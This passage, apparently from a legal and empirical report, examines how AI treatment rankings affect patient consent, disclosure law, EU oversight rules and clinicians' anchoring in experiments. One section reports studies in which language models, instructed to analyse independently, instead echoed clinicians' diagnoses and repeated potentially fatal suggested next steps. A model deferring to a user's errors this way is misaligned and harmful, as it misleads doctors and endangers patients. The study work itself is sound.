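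Some indirect evidence suggests that weighing patients' priorities explicitly can help. In the meta-analysis *Clarifying Values*, multicriteria decision analysis, which scores options much as the table does, led to more value-congruent decisions than other ways of drawing out patients' values. Yilmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, also found better congruence with a related method, although patients did not feel clearer about their values or less torn about the decision. Both papers concern decision aids, so neither tests McDougall's claim directly. A direct test would ask some patients about their values before an AI ranks their treatments and others only afterward, with the same treatments on both lists.

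## Legal analysis: consent, disclosure and human review

The law allows a urologist to leave surveillance off the list of options she gives her patient in some circumstances but not others. Courts have set the rules for this in cases about human doctors, and the same rules will presumably apply to lists that an AI helped to write.

### Who decides which options a patient hears of

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case of a young man who became paralyzed after a back operation and whose surgeon had not warned him of that risk. Doctors could usually defend such silence by showing that other doctors did not disclose the risk either. The court instead asked what a reasonable person in the patient's position would find significant in deciding whether to have the operation. Many US states now use this reasonable-patient test, while many others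 still ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, had about a one-in-ten chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician did not mention this risk, partly because she thought most women told of it would ask for a caesarean. The baby was born with severe disabilities. The Court held that a doctor must take reasonable care to tell the patient about material risks and any reasonable alternative treatments. Inner Temple Library's *Still No(,) More Bolam Please* (2024) explains that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would think it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would.

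Before *Montgomery*, British courts judged a doctor's advice by the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case. Under this test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. *Medical negligence and disclosure of alternative treatments* (2024) describes how *Montgomery* ended the test's use for advice to patients. But someone still had to decide which alternatives were "reasonable", and in 2023 the Court returned much of that decision to doctors.

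The case concerned Neil McCulloch, a 39-year-old who went into hospital in 2012 with chest pains. The cardiologist, Dr. Labinjoh, thought his symptoms did not fit a standard diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. When she saw him during a second stay, he told her he had no pain, so she neither prescribed nor mentioned anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home three days later and died the following day. His family argued that if she had told him about the drugs, he would have taken them and lived. Expert witnesses said that some doctors would have prescribed them, but that a responsible body of opinion supported her decision.

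In *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the family. The court's press summary illustrates which treatments a doctor must discuss, using the example of a diagnosis with ten possible treatments, only four of which the doctor judges reasonable. She need not mention the other six if a responsible body of medical opinion supports her in ruling them out. She must tell the patient about all four reasonable treatments, whichever she recommends, with their advantages, disadvantages and material risks. She must also mention having no treatment, if that is reasonable.

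The family's lawyers wanted judges to decide which alternatives were reasonable. According to the law report of *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), they argued that a doctor's view of what is clinically suitable includes a value judgment the patient may not share, so the *Bolam* test would let the doctor filter the patient's options. This objection to relying on a cardiologist's judgment is very close to McDougall's complaint about the Watson software. The Court answered that judging suitability takes medical expertise. It also did not want to make doctors describe treatments they considered inappropriate, or bombard patients with information.

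Both sides have a point. A list of ten treatments doesn't help patients if six of them are bad. But a doctor can call a treatment "unreasonable" because it doesn't work or because they think its benefits don't justify its side effects, and a patient might disagree with the second judgment. *McCulloch* lets professional opinion settle both kinds of judgment.

The decision does not let a doctor mention only the treatment she prefers, and Crown Office Chambers' *McCulloch* (2023) puts this limit first in its account of the ruling. The urologist in the constructed example considers surgery, radiotherapy and surveillance all reasonable, so under UK law she would have to discuss all three. The case of the surgeon in Rapid City is less certain. If he accepted that breast-sparing surgery was reasonable but preferred to remove the breast, these rules would have required him to offer the choice. If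 he sincerely thought breast-sparing surgery unreasonable, whether he had to offer it would depend on whether a responsible body of surgeons agreed with him.

### When an AI has shortened the list

Suppose an AI cuts the ten treatments to four. If the doctor goes through all ten and agrees, *McCulloch* applies as before, because the judgment is hers even though the software suggested it.

It is different if she reads only the four. The Court's rule protects a doctor who has considered a treatment and judged it unreasonable for her patient, and she has not considered the other six. A judge might still find for her if responsible doctors who did consider the six would have left them out. But if she would have called one of them reasonable herself, it is hard to see how she could rely on a clinical judgment she never made. *McCulloch* was not about software, so a later court would have to settle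 this.

The *Bolam* test may also become a weaker check if most doctors use the same system. Experts who testify that they too would have left a treatment out may have learned to do so from that system's list. Judges have a reserve power, from the later case *Bolitho*, to reject a body of medical opinion that does not stand up to logical analysis. If an expert could say only that the system ranks the treatment low, a judge would have good reason to use that power.

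AI can also make a doctor reconsider a treatment she has ruled out. If software had suggested ibuprofen for Neil McCulloch, Dr. Labinjoh would have had to think about it again, though she could lawfully have reached the same conclusion. According to the law report, a doctor may leave out a treatment even when another responsible body of opinion considers it reasonable, so its appearance on an AI's list would hardly oblige her to mention it.

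A doctor might still feel obliged to follow the AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. This pressure, which Funer and Wiesing worried about, might help a patient whose doctor would otherwise have dropped a good option too quickly, but it would hurt a patient who needs the doctor to add an option the AI left out.

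These cases give little guidance on whether the doctor must review an AI's list before the patient sees it. In the Court's example, the doctor talks to the patient, makes at least a provisional diagnosis, narrows the treatments and then explains those that remain. If the patient has already read a chatbot's ranking at home, she still owes him the same explanation before he consents. Review after the patient has seen the list can therefore satisfy the law, as long as it comes before treatment. After treatment, a court cannot restore the patient's choice but can award compensation, generally only if he shows that proper advice would have changed what happened.

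### Is the AI's part in the decision a material fact?

A patient who hears about every reasonable treatment may still want to know that an AI shaped the advice. In *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a Note in the *Michigan Law Review*, Rodriguez (2026) argues that US law should require doctors to disclose this. The Note opens with a patient whose trusted doctor tells her that an MRI scan shows no tumor. Weeks later she learns that an algorithm made that finding. No one had a duty to tell her about the algorithm, and no one could have explained the error if it had been wrong.

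Rodriguez argues from *Canterbury* that if doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would find significant, and such a patient cares who is judging her case, then a machine's substantial role in the judgment is a material fact. Rodriguez supports this by analogy. Courts already treat it as relevant to a patient's autonomy when one surgeon replaces another, when a trainee takes part, or when a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading. In each case the patient may get good care, but not from the person she thought she was relying on.

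Rodriguez's proposed Algorithmic Disclosure Rule would require doctors to acknowledge an AI once it goes from background tool to "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. Radiology is the main example because AI there sorts the queue of scans, flags suspicious areas and shapes the radiologist's first impression, usually without the patient knowing. Doctors would not have to explain how the AI works, and the rule would not give patients a veto over its use or a right to care without it. Professional guidance, hospital policies, product labels and patient decision aids could help implement the rule.

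The analogies are good but not exact. A patient who learns that a trainee will operate can ask for the senior surgeon, but under Rodriguez's rule, a patient who learns that an AI read her scan cannot insist that it be ignored. She can ask how closely the radiologist looked or seek a second opinion, which may make the information worth having, but only while she can still act on it. The MRI example also shows that consent law fits diagnosis awkwardly. The doctor who found no tumor proposed no treatment, so the patient had nothing to accept or refuse, but she lost the chance to ask for another reading.

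The threshold for disclosure will matter a great deal. Di Palma and colleagues' test of material influence would give courts a fairly concrete standard. It would also cover cases where an AI system removed a treatment option without any notice, which is when the patient most needs to know.

Existing US law probably does not go as far as Rodriguez wants. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) asks whether a doctor who recommends a drug to prevent HIV, partly because a program predicted the patient's risk, must mention the program. He thinks informed consent law might require disclosing AI when the patient asks about it, when the system is especially opaque, when it plays an unusually large role in the decision, or when the hospital uses it to save money rather than improve care, but he is not certain even in these situations. *Ethical Obligations to Inform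 Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) points out that doctors already use software that reads heart tracings and computerized risk scores, usually without discussing them with patients.

A legislature could settle the matter, but much would depend on how it drafted the law, as Illinois's example shows. *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) reproduces the abstract of Travis Gilly's article on the state's 2025 law about AI in therapy. The law requires therapists to disclose the specific tool and its purpose, and a line about AI in a general intake form does not count as consent. It also exempts physicians, so it covers an advanced practice psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist.

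### Hatherley's case against a duty to disclose

The philosopher Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that doctors do nothing wrong if they don't tell patients they use these systems. He is writing about ethics, not law, but one of the arguments he criticizes is the materiality argument that Rodriguez relies on.

Hatherley rejects the argument, made by some defenders of disclosure, that AI use is material because many patients would change their decisions if they knew about it. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment on learning that their doctor was gay, but doctors would not therefore have to tell them. He considers people's tendency to distrust algorithms, even those that outperform humans, an irrational bias that a "reasonable" patient would not have. He adds that researchers have observed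 this bias toward algorithms but not toward doctors who use them. Borrowing from Cohen, he also compares AI to the other influences on a doctor's advice, such as half-remembered lectures, journal articles and her last thirty patients, which nobody expects her to list.

This argument is stronger against a general duty to mention AI than against Rodriguez's narrower rule. A lecture or textbook does not rank this patient's options. A patient can also have a rational reason for wanting to know about the AI. For example, the system may rank treatments by survival when she cares more about comfort.

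Hatherley replies that embedded values do not threaten autonomy if the AI only assists, the doctor knows which values it contains, and she discusses the options responsibly with the patient. A textbook that puts tight control of blood sugar ahead of avoiding dangerous lows contains values in the same way. That seems right when his conditions hold. However, a doctor who did not notice that surveillance was missing does not meet them, and Watson's users could not easily have known what its trainers preferred.

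Hatherley's more worrying claim is that a duty to disclose could harm patients. If a system performs badly on people unlike those in its training data, the hospital should test it, restrict it or not use it. Asking the patient to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could have reduced the risk, and presumably onto the patient. Hatherley also fears that disclosure would make improper uses look acceptable, since the doctor could say she had done her duty by mentioning the AI. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* makes a similar argument. Consent may be appropriate when there is a real choice about whether to use a tool, but it cannot make up for a tool that does not meet proper standards.

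This danger depends partly on the legal effect of a signed form. Careless treatment and failure to disclose a risk are separate grounds for suing, and disclosing a risk does not normally excuse careless treatment. A hospital that disclosed its use of a bad system could therefore still be liable for using it. The effect on clinics' behavior is harder to rule out, because a clinic under pressure may well find it cheaper to add a paragraph to a form than to test software on its own patients.

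Still, Hatherley objects to disclosure as a substitute for safety, and a legislature could require both. His reply about opacity does more damage to the case for disclosure. A doctor who cannot explain an AI's recommendation still cannot explain it after admitting that she used it. Telling the man with prostate cancer that "an AI helped with this" is much less useful than telling him that "there are three reasonable treatments, and the software ranked them by how well they prevent spread." A doctor can say the second only if she has examined the list herself.

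Hatherley limits his argument to systems that support a clinician's decision, so it does not cover a chatbot that gives a patient a diagnosis, or software that renews a prescription on its own, as in the Utah pilot, for which the state waived some of its rules. Not telling patients about the AI seemed harmless because a doctor would weigh its output with everything else she knew, but patients cannot count on that in these cases.

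### How a doctor's signature can weaken a claim to an explanation

European law approaches the issue through data protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the result, which is in effect a right to late review. The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such decisions.

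Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*), points out that most AI in clinics falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. Human oversight, which is supposed to protect the patient, may therefore also weaken the patient's legal claim to an explanation.

Suppose two hospitals use the same AI to choose between surgery and surveillance. At the first, the software books the operation without human review. At the second, a urologist clicks "approve" after ten seconds, as she does for every patient. The second patient's case gets hardly more human judgment than the first's, but the second hospital can say that a doctor decided. Patients who say they want a human to review the AI's work presumably want more than this.

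Courts can look past a person's formal approval and examine how much the decision relied on an automated result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision when a lender draws strongly on it. A patient could argue the same about an AI ranking that his doctors nearly always follow. But he would have to prove that they follow it, probably with records that only the hospital has. The argument is also harder to make in medicine than in lending because doctors have a duty to examine and advise their patients.

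Review can still benefit patients despite the paradox. A conscientious urologist can restore a missing option before treatment, which most people would value more than a right to information about an algorithm. But the paradox does mean that the law should not treat a doctor's presence as proof that the patient needs no explanation. Ankolekar adds that a clinician who has already deferred to the AI may simply pass on its conclusion when the patient asks her for an explanation.

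According to Ankolekar, an explanation that patients could use would cover what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is, where it is known to perform badly, and what the viable alternatives are. The alternatives matter most here, and a doctor can explain them even if the algorithm is a complete black box.

### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and decide in a particular case to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stop the system safely. A separate article requires organizations using the system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with suitable training and authority.

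None of this specifies when a medical recommendation must be reviewed. A hospital could have a doctor check each one before or after the patient hears it and claim to comply either way, provided the oversight suits the risks. The word "reverse" suggests that some review will happen after the output has taken effect, which is acceptable for a referral but not for surgery that can't be undone, such as removing a prostate. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features, generally forbidding any action until at least two people have separately confirmed the match, but it has no equivalent rule for treatment.

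Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organization bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and that decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that are not solely automated, so a doctor's involvement would not defeat the claim. Because the explanation comes after the decision, it may come too late to change the treatment.

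Article 86 of the Act gives patients a narrower legal basis for seeking explanations of AI-driven medical recommendations than Ankolekar describes. It covers only systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency patient triage and eligibility for public health services. Most software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment counts as high-risk because it is a medical device under the product laws in Annex I, not because it appears in Annex III. A patient whom an AI places low in an emergency queue may therefore have a right to an explanation that the man with prostate cancer lacks.

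The dates have changed since Ankolekar wrote in March 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. As of December 2026, the timetable is as follows:

| Rule | Systems covered | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, oversight | Annex III uses, such as emergency triage | 2 December 2027 |
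| Article 14, oversight | High-risk AI in Annex I products, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, explanation | Annex III uses, with one exception outside medicine | 2 August 2026 |

Article 86 seems to apply from the Act's general starting date, because the regulation does not postpone it. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

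The Act will generally apply to a high-risk system put on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private clinic that buys a treatment-ranking program in early 2028 and never significantly changes it might therefore never come under Article 14. It would still have to follow national consent law, which already applies to the doctor who explains the program's list.

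## Experiments on clinicians: who judges first, and how many options the AI shows

Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that a doctor who approves an AI's recommendation has judged the case for herself. Researchers have tested this by giving clinicians cases with AI advice, some of it wrong, and seeing what they decide. Some experiments vary whether the clinician commits to an answer before seeing the AI's, and others vary how many options the AI shows. Nearly all of them measure accuracy, but they still matter for a patient's choice because a doctor is unlikely to offer a treatment or pursue a diagnosis she has stopped considering.

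### How far AI advice moves clinicians

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The experimenters had simulated the product, making its first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

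This compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so part of the drop is presumably due to the correct ones helping. A product with a 30 percent error rate would also hopefully not reach a clinic. Still, the experiment shows that years of practice reduce automation bias but don't eliminate it.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in *Stuck on Suggestions*, which used a real AI and also measured each person's unaided judgment. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with the AI's estimates shown. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned initially correct estimates at a rate of about 7 percent. The AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one did. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made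 the errors larger, which supports Funer and Wiesing's worry about doctors who are too rushed to check.

Clinicians can also rely too little on AI. At a meeting covered in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar described his Harvard team's randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI beat 78 percent of the radiologists on one measure, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average. The team's explanation was that the radiologists gave the output too little weight.

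A patient can lose an option when a doctor defers too much to the AI and misses the diagnoses and treatments it missed, or defers too little and misses those that only the AI found. Asking the doctor to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's should reduce the first risk, but it might increase the second.

### Committing to an answer first

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on whether it matters if clinicians make a judgment before seeing the AI's output. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars each looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI, which averaged the predictions of eight neural networks, put a red triangle next to any finding it rated at least 60 percent likely. Eleven radiologists saw the X-ray and the AI's output together. The other eight recorded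 a provisional answer before seeing the AI's output, and could then change it.

The AI-first readers agreed with the AI on 91 percent of findings, and the clinician-first readers agreed on 89 percent. The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most dogs, and nearly everyone agreed that they were absent. When the AI flagged a finding, AI-first readers also reported it 71 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for clinician-first readers.

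The clearest evidence of anchoring comes from findings close to the AI's 60 percent cutoff. A finding the AI rated 60 percent likely got a triangle and one rated 59 percent did not, although the X-rays should have been about equally convincing. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that crossing the cutoff raised the chance that a reader would report a finding by 24 percentage points in the AI-first group and 11 points in the clinician-first group. Clinician-first readers rarely changed an answer after seeing the triangles, so most of their 11 points probably came from real differences between the X-rays. That would leave roughly 13 points as the effect of seeing the triangle early. The effect was concentrated in findings that were not critical for the animal. For critical findings, both groups confirmed the AI's flags about equally often.

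Agreeing less with the AI did not make the clinician-first readers more accurate. They were right on 90 percent of findings, compared with 91 percent for the AI-first readers and 94 percent for the AI alone. (Accuracy is a poor measure here. Only 7 percent of the findings were present, so a reader who reported nothing at all would have scored 93 percent.) Fogliato and colleagues also looked separately at the findings on which they expected radiologists to disagree least:

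| | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first readers correct | 96% | 62% |
| Clinician-first readers correct | 94% | 66% |

With so few readers, the four-point gap when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. But the pattern would be expected if committing to a judgment first makes people less responsive to the AI, whether its advice is right or wrong.

Judging first also seems to make clinicians less responsive to other input. The clinician-first readers changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and kept about 95 percent of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. A clinician-first rule may therefore replace anchoring on the AI's answer with anchoring on the clinician's own. When they disagreed with the AI, clinician-first readers also marked findings as ones they would want a colleague to look at less often than AI-first readers did.

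This last result suggests that a clinician-first rule may not keep a patient's options open. Suppose a urologist writes down "surgery" for the man with prostate cancer, then finds that the AI ranks surveillance first. If she behaves like these radiologists, she will probably stay with surgery and feel little need to consult anyone. Had she seen the AI's ranking at the start, the disagreement might have sent her to a colleague, who might have mentioned surveillance too. This is only a possibility, because choosing a treatment is different from reading an X-ray, but it shows how a clinician who judges independently of the AI could still be closed to alternatives.

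### Seventy physicians and two orders of work

Physicians changed their answers far more readily in *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025). The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, came out in March 2026 with the same main results and a stronger warning that the trial was exploratory.

Seventy US physicians, almost all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyze each case independently, then compare its analysis with the physician's and criticize both. Twenty-seven physicians saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with the help of resources such as Google and medical databases. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its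 response, and revised or kept their answers.

The AI-first group scored 85 percent on average and the clinician-first group 82 percent. Both did better than the 75 percent that physicians in the clinician-first group had scored with ordinary resources alone, before they consulted the AI. The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant, but Everett and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

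Both versions of the paper give two scores for the AI working alone, 90 percent in the abstract and 87 percent in the results. The 90 appears to be the median, 89.5, rounded up, while the 87 is an average. The physicians' scores are also averages, so 87 is the fairer comparison. It is slightly higher than the scores of both physician groups, but the differences are not statistically significant.

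The order did affect scores on one part of the test, the final diagnosis and next steps, where AI-first physicians did 8.9 percent better, or about a third of a point out of four. Reading the AI's analysis early might help physicians think. But anchoring would also produce this result when the AI is usually right, since a physician who copied GPT-4's answers would have done well on these cases. The scores therefore don't show whether physicians weighed the AI's suggestions or just adopted them.

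The two groups' software differed in display as well as order. In the clinician-first group, the AI was supposed to show a comparison of the two analyses automatically, though it left this out in 10 percent of cases. In the AI-first group, the comparison was optional. The result therefore reflects the combined difference in order and display.

Clinician-first physicians revised their first answers more readily than the radiologists had. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Fourteen of them wrote nothing to the AI beyond what the study required, and all 14 still changed something. Perhaps they were more willing to revise because GPT-4 gave reasons, whereas the X-ray system gave only a triangle and a percentage, or because the trial made them decide explicitly whether to keep each answer. Neither study tested these explanations.

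Everett and colleagues had the AI offer five possible diagnoses and seven next steps to broaden the physicians' thinking, but the test asked physicians for only three of each. Graders gave a point for each plausible diagnosis among the three, so a doctor who wanted to keep a fourth possibility open for her patient could not earn a point for it.

### When the AI has seen the clinician's answer

The clinician-first order has another drawback, which Everett and colleagues noticed while reading the transcripts. The AI's analysis often resembled what the physician had just pasted in, even though the researchers had instructed it to do its own analysis before considering the physician's. They checked 58 cases, half from each group, against the initial answers of clinician-first physicians. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when it had been given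 the physician's answers, compared with 3 percent when it had not. For next steps, complete overlap was 52 percent, compared with 24 percent.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this on a much larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* through eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Qwen. They tested some models at several settings for how long the model reasons before answering, which made 21 versions in all. Each version analyzed each case 20 times from the description alone and 20 times with an expert clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps attached. The prompt again included an instruction not to mimic the clinician.

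The models shared three or more diagnoses with the expert in 65.8 percent of simulations when they worked alone, and in 93.5 percent after they received the expert's list. For next steps, the share rose from 20.3 to 53.8 percent. The researchers found a similar effect when they gave GPT-4o the answers that real physicians had written in the earlier trial.

More agreement with an expert is not necessarily bad. The expert's list always contained the correct diagnosis, and every version of every model became more likely to include that diagnosis, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain was presumably copying, as Lopez and colleagues acknowledge. But people ask for a second opinion partly to hear something new. The AI was instructed to give three to seven diagnoses, so each one it repeats from the clinician takes a place that a new one could have filled.

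Suppose a doctor lists four possible causes of a patient's fever. An AI that has not seen the doctor's list names six causes, including two of the doctor's, so it adds four. An AI that has seen the list also names six, but includes all four of the doctor's, so it adds only two. These numbers are invented. Lopez and colleagues measured how much of the clinician's list the AI repeated, not how many new items it added, but unless the AI's list gets longer, more repetition means fewer additions.

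The repetition is also hard to detect, because the AI presents the result as its own analysis. A patient who hears that "the AI came to the same conclusion" may take this as independent confirmation and see no reason to look further. The repetition also reduces the number of disagreements, so the second physician whom Kempt and Nagel propose for such cases would be called in less often.

#### What happens when the clinician is wrong

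To test the effect of misleading reasoning, Lopez and colleagues removed the correct diagnosis from the expert's list and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might plausibly suggest. The AI's list then included the correct diagnosis an average of 5.4 percentage points less often than when the AI worked alone. The drop was statistically significant for 14 of the 21 versions. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro hardly changed.

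Some models were more likely to leave out the correct diagnosis when the clinician had left it out, even though nobody had argued against it. If the surgeon in Rapid City had given an AI his own plan and asked for its opinion, it might have been less likely to mention breast-sparing surgery than if he had given it only the patient's details. This is a guess, because the experiment covered diagnoses and tests, not treatments.

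The models also repeated harmful suggestions. Clinicians rated 246 of the misleading next steps by how badly they could hurt the patient. On average, a model repeated 32.1 percent of the potentially fatal ones at least once in 20 attempts. The rate was 77.8 percent for GPT-4o and 11.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. The large differences between models suggest that the choice of model matters a good deal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not apply to the ones clinics use now.

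#### Remedies for a compliant AI

Lopez and colleagues tested several remedies. The simplest was to add a statement of doubt to the clinician's input, beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning", and another was to tell the AI that the user was an inexperienced clinician. They tried these separately and together on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For GPT-5 without extended reasoning, misleading input had cut the rate of correct diagnoses from 75.5 to 65.1 percent, and all three approaches eliminated this drop. They also preserved the benefit of an expert's input.

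They worked less well on the most dangerous suggestions. The share of moderate-harm steps that the models repeated in most of their attempts fell from 24.2 to 1.2 percent, but the share for potentially fatal steps fell only from 3.7 to 2.9 percent. A doctor who is wrong but confident is also unlikely to type that she lacks confidence, so a hospital would probably have to build the sentence into the software.

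Another remedy was to run the same case 20 times and keep only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the answers. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1 to 5.3 percent, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested. This looks like a good tradeoff for safety, but it is less obviously good for the patient's range of options, because a majority vote will tend to discard unusual suggestions that an unusual patient may need.

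More reasoning time helped in some model families. With GPT-5, it reduced the damage from a misleading list but also made the model harder to correct. When GPT-5 had chosen the wrong diagnosis and a clinician argued for the right one, it switched 86.4 percent of the time without extended reasoning and about 26 percent at high reasoning. A doctor reviewing the output of such a system can still overrule it, even if arguing with it doesn't change its answer.

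For models that are easily swayed, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list before telling it what the clinician thinks. The doctor can still judge first. She can write down her own diagnosis, give the AI only the facts of the case, and then compare the two independently made lists. Some physicians in the earlier trial did roughly this by mistake when they forgot to paste in their answers. However, the doctor may still stick to her first judgment, and any further conversation reveals her view to the AI.

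Having the clinician judge first can also take longer. Fogliato and colleagues found no difference in time between the two orders, but in the trial with GPT-4, clinician-first physicians who followed the instructions spent 92 seconds longer on each case. For a doctor who sees 40 cases a day, that would add about an hour.

In *If I Had All the Time in the World*, Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) studied eye doctors at a Danish hospital who used an AI to look for diabetic eye disease. The doctors recognized the danger of anchoring, but when six of them tried measures against it, such as justifying a decision or considering the opposite one, concern about the extra time was common. They had to finish each patient's results within an hour, while the patient waited at the hospital. The AI also marked signs of only that one disease, so an image without marks could look reassuring even if the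 patient had glaucoma or a tumor. This is another way a correct output can narrow the diagnoses a doctor considers.

### One recommendation or several

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) designed the experiment in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* expecting that an AI would sway doctors less if it showed them several options instead of one. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the resulting circulatory problems with fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but how much of each to give is often uncertain.

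For each patient, the AI in the experiment found the 100 most similar moments in earlier patients' records and recommended the treatment that was followed by the fewest deaths. When it was checked against the records of 6,928 other patients, its recommendations looked better overall than what the doctors had done. But its advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, and the experiment used only complex cases.

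In the experiment, 228 US critical care physicians each read four to six cases and chose a treatment for the next four hours from a list of 14 to 16. The researchers randomly assigned them to see a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician saw no advice for one randomly chosen case. Five experienced specialists had scored every treatment by how likely it was to help or harm the patient, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top score for that case.

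| What the physician saw | Chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The only statistically significant difference between the groups was that physicians who saw a single recommendation did better than those who saw options to avoid. They also did better than physicians who saw options to consider (p = 0.14) and unaided physicians (p = 0.077), but those differences could have been due to chance. The experiment therefore did not establish that any form of this AI's advice was better than none, or that one recommendation is better than several. It also gives no support to the idea that several are better.

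Physicians who saw no advice chose, as a group, an average of 7.7 different treatments for the same case. A patient's treatment could therefore depend heavily on which physician was on duty, much as a woman's breast surgery once depended on where she lived.

#### How physicians improved on poor advice

The most surprising result in the table is that physicians who saw a single recommendation scored 56.3 percent, while the recommendation itself scored only 31.8 percent. These physicians chose the exact treatment it named 26.8 percent of the time, compared with 8.0 percent for unaided physicians, so ignoring the recommendation does not explain their better results. They were also not clearly better at rejecting it when it was poor.

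Physicians often changed part of the AI's recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the number of vasopressors along the other. If the AI recommended more than a liter of fluid and no vasopressor, a physician who gave the fluid but added one vasopressor moved one square. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose a neighboring square 38.8 percent of the time, up from 25.5 percent without advice. When it was good, they did so 21.3 percent of the time, down from 48.7 percent. The increase alone was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two changes was. When the recommendation was poor, neighboring treatments were also far more likely to be optimal than those further away.

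Some of the same researchers had seen this in an earlier study, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), in which 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while using a different sepsis system. Some ignored it and others relied on it, but many "negotiated", following one part of a recommendation and changing or delaying another. In the new experiment, a few physicians, most of them in the single-recommendation group, said the advice had made them reconsider the patient. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

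This is encouraging for clinician review because it means that doctors can do more with an AI's output than accept or reject it. But adjusting a recommendation works only if the right treatment is close to it. If an AI recommends surgery for the man with prostate cancer, his urologist might consider a different surgical technique, but she won't arrive at surveillance by making small adjustments to a surgical plan.

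#### Longer lists and warnings

Physicians shown options to consider chose one of them 38.5 percent of the time, while unaided physicians chose those same treatments 15.6 percent of the time. The size of the shift did not clearly depend on whether the options were good. Several physicians were uncomfortable when the AI suggested conflicting treatments with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues think the longer list distracted physicians from the patient.

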